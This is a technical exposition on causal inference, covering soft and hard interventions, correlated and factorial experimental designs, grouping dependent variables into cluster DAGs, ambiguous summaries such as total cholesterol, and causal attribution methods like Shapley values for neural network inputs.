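Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, notes that Woodward's definition admits only hard interventions. A soft intervention can still reveal an effect, but the experimenter has to compare the right groups. Let income be X ← S + G, where S is background with variance 1 and G is the grant, which a fair coin sets to 0 or 1 (in units of $10,000). Let health be Y ← X + S. If we compare participants by income, health appears to rise by 1.8 per unit, because people with higher incomes still tend to have better backgrounds. Comparing those who received the grant with those who did not gives the correct difference of 1. Economists use the same reasoning when they treat an outside influence on X as an instrumental variable.

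When an experimenter intervenes on several variables, the choice between hard and soft interventions also determines which effect the experiment measures. In the earlier example, dry fertiliser makes soil hold more water. If the researcher fixes both the fertiliser and the water content of the soil, the arrow between them disappears and the effect of fertiliser is 1. If the researcher instead adds fertiliser to some plots and, independently, water to some plots, the arrow remains and the effect of fertiliser is 2.6. Both values are correct, because 1 is the effect at a fixed water content and 2.6 is the effect on land that the farmer otherwise leaves alone.

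A hard intervention on X2 removes the arrows into X2, so it cannot show whether X1 affects X2. Eberhardt and Scheines consider how many experiments it takes, in the worst case, to find all the arrows among N variables when nobody knows beforehand which are causes and which are effects. If each experiment intervenes on one variable, it takes N − 1 experiments with either hard or soft interventions. If each experiment can intervene on several variables at once, it takes log₂(N) + 1 experiments with hard interventions and one with soft interventions. For eight variables, these numbers are seven, four and one.

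These results assume no hidden common causes, no effects that cancel out exactly, and enough data to rule out sampling error. Soft interventions need more data than hard ones for equally reliable tests, and they are more vulnerable to hidden common causes. Most importantly, the results for simultaneous interventions assume that the experimenter assigns them independently. Eberhardt and Scheines point out that if a researcher always switches all the hard interventions on and off together, the data may not reveal the causal structure, however many cases there are.

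### Correlated assignments

Suppose the researcher now controls fertiliser and water separately on 400 plots, setting each to high (+1) or low (−1). The yield equation is again Y ← X1 + 2·X2 + noise. For each plot, the researcher chooses the fertiliser level by flipping a fair coin, then sets water to the same level with probability 0.9 and to the opposite level otherwise. Both assignments have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

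| Fertiliser | Water | Expected number of plots | Average yield, relative to the usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 180 | 3 |
| High | Low | 20 | −1 |
| Low | High | 20 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 180 | −3 |

Plots with high fertiliser yield 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6 on average, and plots with low fertiliser yield −2.6. A linear regression of yield on fertiliser alone therefore has a slope of 2.6, although the effect of fertiliser is 1. More plots would not reduce this error. The coin for fertiliser also affects yield through the water, so it is not a valid intervention variable for fertiliser alone.

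The two assignments are still a valid intervention on the pair. They affect yield only through fertiliser and water, and they are independent of the soil and everything else in the noise term. Each row of the table therefore gives the correct result of one joint intervention, and the researcher can separate the effects by comparing plots with the same amount of water. Among plots with high water, moving fertiliser from −1 to +1 raises the yield from 1 to 3, or by 1 per unit. A regression on both variables makes such comparisons across all the plots and recovers the true effects, 1 for fertiliser and 2 for water.

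The price is precision, because the comparison relies on the 40 or so plots where the two levels differ. With correlation r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be under independent assignment. At r = 0.8 that is 2.78, so the researcher needs about 1,110 plots to get the precision that 400 would have given. The sum of the two effects, by contrast, becomes easier to estimate as the correlation rises:

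| Correlation | Slope on X1 alone | Variance of each separate effect | Variance of the sum of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 3 | cannot be estimated | 0.5 |

(The variances are relative to independent assignment with the same number of plots.)

When the correlation is 1, the two variables have the same level in every plot. Effects of 1 and 2, 3 and 0, or −4 and 7 then fit the data equally well, so the researcher can estimate only their sum, 3.

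Correlation can also arise by chance. If the researcher tosses separate coins for fertiliser and water on 16 plots, the correlation in the sample will typically be around 0.25, positive or negative, which shifts the slope in a regression on fertiliser alone by about 0.5. The researcher can make the correlation zero by randomly assigning exactly four plots to each combination of fertiliser and water.

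### Interaction and factorial designs

Independent assignment separates additive effects, but if two variables interact, the average effect of one depends on how the experimenter assigns the other. Eberhardt describes a car whose motor starts only if the tank has petrol and the battery has charge. Let X1 be 1 if the tank is full and 0 if it is empty, let X2 be 1 if the battery is charged and 0 if it is dead, and let Y be 1 if the motor starts and 0 if it doesn't, so Y ← X1·X2. If two fair coins set X1 and X2, filling the tank raises the chance of starting by 0.5 on average, but if nine batteries in ten have charge, it raises the chance by 0.9.

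The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore defines the effect of a change in X relative to the values of the other causes, which it calls the background. Woodward likewise defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold all the other variables in the set at some fixed values. Petrol therefore counts as a direct cause if changing it makes a difference at even one setting of the battery.

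An experimenter who changes one thing at a time can miss such effects altogether. Starting from an empty tank and a dead battery, filling the tank does nothing, and so does charging the battery. A factorial design avoids this by including every combination of values. With two two-valued variables there are four combinations, and the interaction is

(Y at 1,1 − Y at 0,1) − (Y at 1,0 − Y at 0,0),

which is the effect of X1 when X2 = 1 minus its effect when X2 = 0. For the car it is 1, and for an additive outcome it is 0. The researcher should then report the effect of X1 at each value of X2, together with the joint effect of setting both.

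If the outcome is additive, the factorial design wastes no cases, because every case contributes to both estimates. However, with equal numbers in the four groups, the estimated interaction has four times the variance of the estimated average effect of X1, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many cases. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional two-valued variable, reaching 1,024 with ten variables.

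Even a factorial design averages over the causes it leaves out. Eberhardt constructs a model with two hidden variables, u and v, in which x affects z both directly and through y. When u = 1 and y is held at 1, setting x to 1 lowers the probability that z = 1 from 0.8 to 0.65 if v = 1, and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 if v = 0. Since v = 1 in 40 percent of cases, the average stays at 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8. Eberhardt shows that no experiment on x, y and z can distinguish this model from one in which x has no direct effect on z, even an experiment that independently randomises any two of them. Exact cancellation requires finely tuned numbers and should be rare, but effects can partly cancel without such tuning, so an experimenter who finds a small average effect cannot assume that it is small in every case.

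### What to do when some combinations cannot occur

Independent assignment is the best choice when all combinations are available. Often some are not. A combination may be unsafe, or no available method may produce it. It may also be impossible by definition, as when one variable is the total of several others; setting such a total is ambiguous in any case. A computed model will still return an answer for do(X1=1, X2=0) if nobody can bring that combination about, but the answer then rests entirely on the equations, with no observation to check it. (For a network's hidden activations the problem is different, since a tester can produce combinations that never occur naturally.)

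If the researcher cannot combine high fertiliser with low water and divides the plots equally among the other three combinations, the fertiliser and water assignments have a correlation of 0.5. A comparison by fertiliser alone now gives an effect of 2 instead of 1. A regression on both variables still gives the right answer because the outcome is additive, but the researcher can no longer use the data to check that it is additive. In the car example, suppose nobody can test a full tank with a dead battery. The motor starts when the tank is full and the battery is charged, and it does not start when the tank is empty, whether or not the battery is charged. These results fit Y ← X1·X2 and Y ← X1 equally well, and an experimenter who assumes additivity will conclude that the battery is irrelevant.

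The researcher could also narrow the ranges until every combination is possible, for example by comparing moderate rather than extreme levels of fertiliser and water. This keeps the assignments independent, but smaller changes produce smaller differences in yield. Halving both ranges quadruples the number of plots needed to estimate the effect per unit with the same precision, and the results don't show what happens at the extremes.

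Varying one variable while holding the other fixed needs fewer combinations. If the researcher keeps water high, they can compare high and low fertiliser without needing high fertiliser on dry land. The result applies only to well-watered plots unless there is independent reason to think the effects are additive. Learning about water requires a second series of plots, and if the researcher splits 400 plots equally between the two series, each estimate has twice the variance that a factorial design would give. The researcher also has to set the water level rather than select plots that happen to be wet, because selection is not an intervention and can introduce confounding if fertiliser affects wetness and some hidden feature of the soil affects both wetness and yield.

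If the two variables can only move together, the remaining option is to report their joint effect. Going from low to high on both raises the yield by 6, or 3 for each unit by which both increase. Measuring this takes only two combinations and no assumption of additivity, and a farmer who always changes both together needs to know nothing more. But the figure of 3 applies only when both increase by the same amount. If water rises by only half a unit for each unit of fertiliser, the gain is 2, which the researcher could not have predicted from the joint effect. If the researcher also knows that the effects are additive and that neither fertiliser nor water reduces the yield, then each contributes between 0 and 3 per unit.

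## Grouping dependent variables into one set variable

An analyst who finds that two variables are dependent, and cannot say why, can treat them as a single variable with two components. Exogenous independence then has to hold only between groups, and the members of a group may depend on each other in any way. But the analyst can no longer answer some questions about individual members, because the grouped model predicts only the effects of setting a whole group.

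### Building the grouped model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Partition the endogenous variables into groups, so that each variable belongs to exactly one group. A group may have a single member.
2. Replace each group by a set variable, which is a vector with the members as its components.
3. Combine the members' equations into one equation, which computes the whole vector from the other groups and a joint exogenous term. This term collects the exogenous inputs of all the members.
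4. Check that the joint exogenous terms of different groups are independent of each other.

*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) defines models in which the noise vectors of different groups must be independent, but the components of one vector need not be. A hidden cause that affects two members of the same group doesn't violate this requirement, because it enters only one of the combined equations. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues, 2026) therefore deletes such a cause from the graph when grouping the two variables it affects. If one of those variables lies outside the group, the two-headed arrow representing the cause stays.

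The derivation of truncated factorisation carries over, with vectors in place of single values and joint exogenous terms in place of single inputs. If the groups G_1, …, G_K are in causal order, the result is

P(g_1, …, g_K) = the product of P(g_k | pa(G_k)) over all k,

where pa(G_k) contains the values of the groups with an arrow into G_k. An intervention on a group removes that group's factor. Each factor is a joint distribution over the members of one group, so the formula says nothing about how they depend on each other. This freedom costs data. A group of ten two-valued variables without parents has 1,023 free probabilities, compared with ten if the variables were independent.

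The relations inside a group need not be causal. Ninad and colleagues allow hidden common causes, feedback loops, near-duplicates and purely statistical associations. One of their examples is whether sea surface temperatures across the Pacific affect air pressure over the Atlantic. Each temperature field consists of many grid points, and a causal graph of those points would depend heavily on the grid's resolution, but the question about the two regions makes sense without one.

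Groups usually come from knowledge of the subject, as with the two oceans. *Joint Causal Structure and Cluster Discovery Using Variational Inference* (2026) describes grouping as useful when hidden common causes make the noise terms dependent. It proposes learning the groups and the graph together from observational data. Dependence alone is a poor reason to group variables, because a cause and its effect are also dependent, and grouping them removes their causal relationship from the model.

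### Two variables that agree nine times in ten

Let X1 and X2 be fair binary variables that agree with probability 0.9. Their equations are X1 ← U1 and X2 ← U2, where U1 and U2 are dependent. The equation for Y is Y ← X2, so X1 has no effect on Y.

| Value | P(Y=1) among records with this value | P(Y=1) after setting this value |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| (X1, X2) = (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (X1, X2) = (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
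| (X1, X2) = (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (X1, X2) = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Among records with X1 = 1, Y is usually 1 because X2 is usually 1. Setting X1 to 1 leaves X2 equal to 1 with probability 1/2, so Y equals 1 half the time.

Grouping the two variables gives a single variable X = (X1, X2) with the joint exogenous term (U1, U2). The graph becomes X → Y, and the factorisation is P(x) × P(y | x). The dependence between U1 and U2 affects only P(x), and an intervention on X removes that factor. Conditioning on the pair therefore gives the same distribution of Y as setting both members at once. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) defines the effect of a group in the same way.

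As before, the records must contain every combination of values that someone might want to set. Here the two variables differ in one record out of ten, which is enough in a large dataset.

### Cluster DAGs

Analysts often know how groups of variables are related without knowing how the variables within each group are related. A data scientist working with health records may know that a patient's medical history came before a prescription, but not how the items in the history influenced each other. *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces a type of graph for this situation, the cluster DAG (directed acyclic graph), which has one node per group. An arrow runs from one group to another if any member of the first is a parent of any member of the second. A two-headed arrow joins two groups if a member of one shares a hidden cause with a member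 of the other. A partition of the variables into groups is admissible if the resulting graph has no cycles.

Many graphs over the individual variables can be compatible with the same cluster DAG. Five variables can form 29,281 different acyclic graphs, even without hidden causes, so nobody could check every possibility for a large group. Anand and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary, because the do-calculus and the standard identification algorithm work directly on the cluster DAG. Any formula the algorithm finds is correct for every compatible graph. If it finds none, the effect is not identifiable in at least one compatible graph, but it may still be identifiable in the true one. Anand and colleagues also show that any SCM has a counterpart over the groups in which all interventional and counterfactual questions about whole groups have the same answers.

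The choice of partition matters a lot. Anand and colleagues use the example of how lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, affects stroke. Their full graph also contains age, blood pressure, comorbidities, medication history and sleep quality.

| Groups with more than one member | Admissible? | Effect of the drug on stroke |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Identifiable by adjusting for blood pressure and medication history |
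| {age, blood pressure, comorbidities, medication history} | Yes | Identifiable through sleep quality |
| {sleep quality, blood pressure} and {age, comorbidities} | Yes | Not identifiable |
| {sleep quality, blood pressure} and {age, comorbidities, medication history} | No | The graph has a cycle |

The second row's formula, front-door adjustment, combines the drug's effect on sleep with the effect of sleep on stroke. It works because the drug in this example affects stroke only through sleep, and it gives the same answer as the first row's adjustment. The third partition merges sleep quality, which the drug affects, with blood pressure, which the first row's formula adjusts for, so neither formula can be used. The cycle in the last row arises because the drug affects sleep, blood pressure affects comorbidities, and medication history affects who gets the drug.

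Merging the variables that an analyst adjusts for can also make an effect unidentifiable. In another of their graphs, covariate Z1 shares a hidden cause with the treatments, and covariate Z2 shares one with the outcomes. Adjusting for Z1 and Z2 as separate variables gives the effect of the treatments on the outcomes. If the analyst groups the treatments, the outcomes and the covariates into three set variables, the covariate group shares hidden causes with both of the other groups, and the effect can no longer be identified.

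Nykänen and colleagues look for groups that an analyst can merge without such losses, at least when the effects of interest are between variables outside the group. They build on *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (2021), which proposed a stricter condition. Their basic requirement, coherence, is that a directed path through the group connects every cause of the group to every variable the group affects. Suppose B affects T1 and T2 affects A, but T1 does not affect T2. Merging T1 and T2 would then create a path from B to A that is not in the original diagram. Coherence rules this out and prevents cycles.

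If a coherent group shares no hidden causes with outside variables, merging it never changes whether an outside effect is identifiable. For groups that do, Nykänen and colleagues give two further sufficient conditions, both requiring a single member to receive every kind of arrow that enters the group. They apply these conditions to a graph of influences on sleep medication use, and merge seven variables into one in three steps. An analyst can then use the smaller graph to decide whether the effects of demography, socioeconomic status and population density are identifiable.

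### Three ways grouping goes wrong

Grouping X1 and X2 creates a cycle if the graph contains X1 → Z → X2, because the group then affects Z and Z affects the group. Suppose X1 is a fair coin, Z copies X1 with probability 0.9, and X2 copies Z with probability 0.9. After do(X1=1, X2=0), Z equals 1 with probability 0.9, since only X1 affects it. Among records with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, Z equals 1 only half the time, because X2 = 0 is evidence that Z was 0. Conditioning on the pair therefore gives a different answer from setting it. The joint intervention is still well defined, but the groups have no causal order, so the factorisation does not apply.

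The simplest fix is to add Z to the group, but the analyst can then no longer ask about the group's effect on Z. The analyst can also leave X1 and X2 separate. A third option is to keep the group and allow the cycle. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends the do-calculus to cluster graphs with cycles, provided that the graph over the individual variables has none. Each extended rule applies only if the step it permits is valid in every graph over the individual variables that is compatible with the cluster graph.

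The number of variables in each group can affect whether a causal effect is identifiable from a cyclic cluster graph. *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in a C-DMG over ADMGs* (2025) gives an example with a cycle that includes X and Y, each a single variable, and a third group W. If the analyst ignores the group sizes, the effect of X on Y appears not to be identifiable. Given that W has exactly two members, only two graphs remain possible, and in both the effect is P(y | x).

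Grouping also does not remove confounding between a member of the group and a variable outside it. In the earlier example, X1 and X2 agree nine times in ten. If a hidden fair coin L instead determines both X2 and Y (X2 ← L and Y ← L), the records stay the same, because Y still always equals X2. Setting the pair to (1, 1) made Y equal 1 with certainty in the original model, but here Y equals 1 only half the time. The pair's joint exogenous term contains L, which also enters the equation for Y, so the exogenous terms of the pair and Y are dependent.

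Confounding of one member can make the effect of the whole group unidentifiable, because the cluster graph does not show which member is confounded. Anand and colleagues give a graph with two treatments and two outcomes in which the joint effect of the treatments is identifiable despite a hidden common cause. After they group the treatments into X and the outcomes into Y, the graph has X → Y and a two-headed arrow between them, and the effect is no longer identifiable.

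Finally, an effect of the group does not tell the analyst what its members do. In the original example, moving the pair from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises Y by 1, and this number gives no hint that X2 is responsible for all of it. Results for all four combinations would show that X1 makes no difference while X2 stays fixed. They would still not show what happens if someone sets X1 and leaves X2 alone, because that depends on why the two agree:

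- If they share a hidden cause, or if X1 copies X2 with probability 0.9, then do(X1=1) makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.5.
- If X2 copies X1 with probability 0.9, then do(X1=1) makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9.

All three explanations produce the same records and the same results for every setting of the pair. For this reason, *Identifying macro causal effects in a C DMG over ADMGs* distinguishes effects between whole groups (macro effects) from effects between individual variables (micro effects).

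### Total cholesterol: a vector reduced to one number

A set variable keeps the value of every member. Researchers often replace the group with a single number, such as a total or an average. This needs a separate justification, because different values of the set variable can have the same total or average.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with two types of cholesterol, HDL and LDL. In their example, HDL protects against heart disease and LDL promotes it. Total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of the two is high. The numbers are invented. The last column belongs to a second version of the example.

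| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Probability of heart disease | The same, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, setting total cholesterol to medium has no definite effect on heart disease. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if a diet does this by raising HDL and lowering LDL, and 0.8 if it does the reverse. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk. Among people whose total cholesterol is naturally medium, the rate is 0.61, which doesn't predict the result of either diet.

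A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show how much the result depended on the researchers' choice of diet. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes this as having happened in medicine, where some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease and others found the opposite. The vector (HDL, LDL) avoids the ambiguity because setting it means choosing a value for each component.

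In the second version, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of reaching a medium total, so setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease. A summary like this can still have an ambiguous effect on another outcome. Spirtes and Scheines include a second disease that depends only on HDL, with probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. Setting the total to medium makes that probability either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the diet.

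Ninad and colleagues defend a more limited use of totals. If the question is only whether the vector (HDL, LDL) causes heart disease, they allow a researcher to test the total instead, as long as the conclusion is about the vector. Testing the total can miss real causes. Suppose risk rises with LDL and falls with HDL by the same amount per unit, and the two vary independently and equally widely. Total cholesterol is then uncorrelated with risk, although both components affect risk. They recognise that summaries can hide causal relations, and propose scores that measure how well the independence relations among the summaries match those among the vectors.

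### When a summary is safe

Rubenstein and colleagues give a general condition for replacing a detailed model with one about summaries. It uses two translations. The first, τ, turns detailed values into summary values, for instance HDL and LDL into their total. The second, ω, turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the summary model, so both diets become do(total = medium). The summary model is consistent with the detailed one if, for every intervention i that the analyst allows,

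P(τ(X) = s | do(i)) = P′(S = s | do(ω(i))),

where X stands for all the detailed variables, S for all the summary variables, and P′ for the probabilities in the summary model. In other words, intervening on the details and then summarising must give the same distribution as summarising the intervention and applying it to the summary model. The first version of the cholesterol example fails because both diets translate into the same intervention, and no single probability of heart disease can equal both 0.1 and 0.8.

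The condition has two further parts. Every intervention in the summary model must correspond to at least one allowed intervention on the details, so that someone could carry it out. And if one detailed intervention only adds to another, its translation must only add to the other's translation. Otherwise, when a researcher fixes one component and then a second, the second step might undo the first in the summary model. Rubenstein and colleagues do not assume independent exogenous variables.

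They prove that averages meet the condition in certain linear models. Suppose each unit of W1 raises Z1 by 2 and Z2 by 1, while each unit of W2 raises Z2 by 3 and leaves Z1 unchanged. Each unit of either W then adds 3 to the total of the Zs, so raising the average of W by 1 raises the average of Z by 3, whether W1 rises by 2, W2 rises by 2 or both rise by 1. Z1 alone would rise by 4, 0 or 2 in these three cases. The theorem requires each W to add the same amount per unit to the total of the Zs, and it requires interventions that set all of the Ws or all of the Zs, but it holds however the exogenous terms depend on each other.

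Whether a summary is safe also depends on which interventions the analyst allows. If doctors set total cholesterol to medium only with one drug, which always produces low HDL and high LDL, then do(total = medium) has a definite result, 0.8. That number would be wrong for a new drug that produces high HDL and low LDL instead.

### Choosing between grouping, modelling and experiment

The choice depends mainly on which intervention the claim is about:

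1. If the claim is about setting all the dependent variables together, group them. Before using the records, check that no causal path leaves the group and returns to it, that the group shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and that the records contain the combinations of interest. If there is a hidden common cause, the cluster DAG may still identify the effect. Replace the vector with a total or an average only if every allowed way of setting that number has the same effect on the outcome.
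2. If the claim is about one member, and the analyst knows how the members come to depend on each other, keep them separate and model the dependence. In the example with Y ← X2, an analyst who knows that X1 does not affect X2, and that nothing else confounds them with Y, can adjust for X2 and gets the correct answer for do(X1=1), 0.5.
3. If the claim is about one member and nobody knows why the members are dependent, or a hidden cause makes the effect unidentifiable, separate them by experiment. Setting X1 alone at random shows its total effect and whether X2 responds. Setting X1 and X2 with independent coins shows what each does while the other stays fixed.
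4. If the claim is about one member but neither modelling nor experiment can separate it from the rest, withdraw the claim and report the effect of the group, together with the combinations of values behind it.

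## Measuring the effect of dependent input features

A tester who changes one input of a trained neural network has to decide what happens to the inputs correlated with it. Suppose a network predicts how many bicycles people will hire on a given day. Input x1 is the day's temperature, and x2 is the usual temperature for that date, which represents the season. Both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The trained network outputs x1.

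If the tester raises x2 from 0 to 1 and keeps x1 fixed, the output does not change. If the day had fallen in a season with x2 = 1 instead of 0, the temperature and the output would both have been 0.8 higher on average. The effect of the season is therefore 0 if we mean changing only x2 in the network's input, and 0.8 if we mean changing the season in the world. The tester can measure the first effect by running the network. Finding the second also requires a causal model of the inputs, which the network's equations do not contain.

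### Changing one input alone

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) also treats a network as an SCM. The inputs in this SCM may share hidden common causes, but they do not affect each other. For example, painting over one patch of a photograph does not change the rest.

They define the average causal effect of setting input x_i to α as

E[y | do(x_i=α)] − the average of E[y | do(x_i=a)] over all values a in the range of x_i.

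Each expectation averages the output y over the other inputs. In the bicycle example, setting x1 to 1 has an effect of 1 if the range is symmetric around 0, and no value of x2 has any effect.

Intervening on x_i breaks the dependence between x_i and the other inputs, but the others still depend on each other. If y = x1·x2·x3 and all the inputs have mean 0, then E[y | do(x1=α)] is α times the covariance of x2 and x3. If x2 and x3 have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, that is 0.8α. A tester who drew x2 and x3 independently would get 0 and conclude that x1 has no average effect.

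The direct way to calculate the effect is to overwrite x_i in every training input, run the network and average the outputs. This is slow for large networks, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation based on the network's second derivatives at the average input and the covariances of the inputs. The approximation can fail if the network behaves unusually near the average input, which for handwritten digits is a blur. It can also fail if the network consists of piecewise linear units, as many do, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the covariances may drop out of the calculation.

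The method needs a correction for recurrent networks that feed each output back in as the next input, because changing an early input also changes later ones. The correction is to run the network forward from the changed input to get the new means and covariances.

In one test, they trained a recurrent network to classify sequences by their first three entries, and it reached 98.94 percent accuracy. Their method gave the third entry a score of zero, while Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's gradient along a path from a baseline input, gave it a positive score. They then replaced one entry at a time with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first entry changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed nine, and replacing the third changed none. The network apparently did not use the third entry, although the true label depended on it. However, replacing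 even the first entry changed only 0.2 percent of predictions, so the noise may have been too mild to reveal a weak dependence on the third.

An average effect can hide interactions. For y = a·b, raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b = 5 and 100 when b = 100. With a baseline of (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives a = 3 a score of about 3.5 in the first case and about 51 in the second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading because a has the same value in both cases, but a single average for a = 3 leaves out a difference that a user may need to know about.

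### Effects that pass through other inputs

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu et al., 2023) objects that this approach misses indirect effects. Its example is a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the real world, status affects education and job role, and education affects job role, but changing the network's input for status changes neither of the other inputs. The distinction between direct and indirect effects matters for fairness, since we may want status to have no direct effect on predicted income but accept an effect through education.

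They compare setting an input X to x with setting it to a baseline x*. Let Z be the inputs that X directly affects in the world.

- The direct effect is the change in the output when X goes from x* to x and Z keeps the values it has under x*.
- The indirect effect is the change in the output when X stays at x* and Z goes from the values it has under x* to those it has under x.

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this can be wrong if X and Z interact. Suppose the output is X·Z and Z is set to the value of X. Moving X from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0.

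To measure indirect effects, the method adds connections between the network's inputs, following a causal graph that the user supplies. Each pass through the data first trains the rest of the network on the real inputs. It then trains the whole network with each input that has causes in the graph replaced by a value computed from those causes, penalising differences between the computed and real values. The method assumes that the inputs have no hidden common causes.

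They tested it on artificial data from these equations, with a little noise added to the last three:

- W is uniform between 0 and 1
- Z ← W/2
- X ← −W − Z
- Y ← X³ + log(Z²)

W affects Y only through Z and X. The error in the estimated effect of W was 0.04 with Reddy and colleagues' method and 0.09 with the average causal effect of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. For Z and X, the two methods had similar errors. When Reddy and colleagues removed the added connections from their network, the error for W rose to 0.08. On a medical dataset about lung cancer, the average error was 0.54 for their method and 0.56 for the closest alternative, a difference well within the variation between runs. The true graph was unknown for a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, so they drew one and used the language model GPT-3.5 to check the arrows.

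All these errors measure the distance from causal effects in the world, so they do not show that the average causal effect is wrong about the network, which is a separate question. The method also requires a new architecture and new training, so it cannot explain a network already in use. To explain such a network without changing it, one can build a separate causal model of its inputs, simulate the intervention in that model and run the network on the results.

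### Three versions of the Shapley value

People who want to explain a single prediction often divide it among the inputs. The most common method is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It starts from the network's average output and reveals the inputs' actual values one at a time. Each input's score is the change in the expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the values of the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs, the score of input i is

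φ_i = the sum over all sets S without i of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.

To calculate v(S), we have to fill in the inputs whose values are not yet known. There are three common ways of doing this, and they give the same scores if the inputs are independent:

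- **Marginal:** draw the unknown inputs from their overall distribution, whatever the values in S.
- **Conditional:** draw them from cases in which the inputs in S have the known values.
- **Causal:** draw them from the distribution that would result if someone set the inputs in S to the known values in the world.

In the bicycle example, take a day with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. The average output is 0. Once x1 is known, the expected output is 1, whether or not x2 is known. The versions differ only in the expected output when x2 alone is known. It is 0 in the marginal version, because x1 still has its overall mean. It is 0.8 in the conditional version, because days with x2 = 1 have an average temperature of 0.8. With two possible orders, the scores are

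- marginal: φ1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ2 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0;
- conditional: φ1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ2 = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

The pair scores 1 in total either way.

The causal scores depend on why the inputs are correlated. The table shows three stories that fit the same data.

| What x2 measures | Why x1 and x2 are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
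|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual temperature for the date | x2 affects x1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Reading at a nearby weather station | Common cause | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Ice cream sales | x1 affects x2 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |

### The case for each version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Setting one of these numbers has no effect on the others, so the unknown inputs keep their overall distribution. This requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs cause the output.

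Janzing and colleagues mainly object that conditional scores can give credit to an input that the algorithm ignores. If two binary inputs are always equal and f = x1, the conditional score of x2 is ¼ when both are 1 and −¼ when both are 0. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, was based on a theory that used conditional expectations. Its developers approximated these with marginal expectations, which Janzing and colleagues argue should replace the conditional ones in the theory itself.

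They also compared the versions on linear models, defining an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one experiment, they repeatedly chose three random features from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings to predict a fourth. The marginal scores came closer to the true contributions. But a coefficient is the effect of changing one input alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether that is the right effect to measure.

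The conditional version has the advantage of using only combinations of inputs that occur in the data. It can also reveal when one input is a proxy for another. If a lender's network uses an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, the marginal score for ethnicity is zero, but the conditional score may show that the output carries information about ethnicity. The conditional score does not show whether changing an applicant's ethnicity, in the input or in the world, would change the output.

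In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues developed the causal version of Shapley values because marginal scores give no credit to root causes that act through other inputs. They tested it on bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., using a model made of decision trees. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 hires, which is low for October and high for December. Marginal scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal scores also gave credit to the season, so they explained the two days differently.

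Heskes and colleagues think this is closer to how people explain things, but acknowledge that user studies would have to confirm it. Similar explanations for the two days are not a defect if the question is what the model does with a temperature of 13 degrees.

Causal scores require knowledge of the world. Heskes and colleagues let the user group the inputs and put the groups in causal order. The user must also say whether the inputs within each group are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect each other. In the bicycle example, with both inputs in one group, the scores are either (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.4), depending on this choice. An analyst who does not know why the inputs are correlated should report both pairs of scores.

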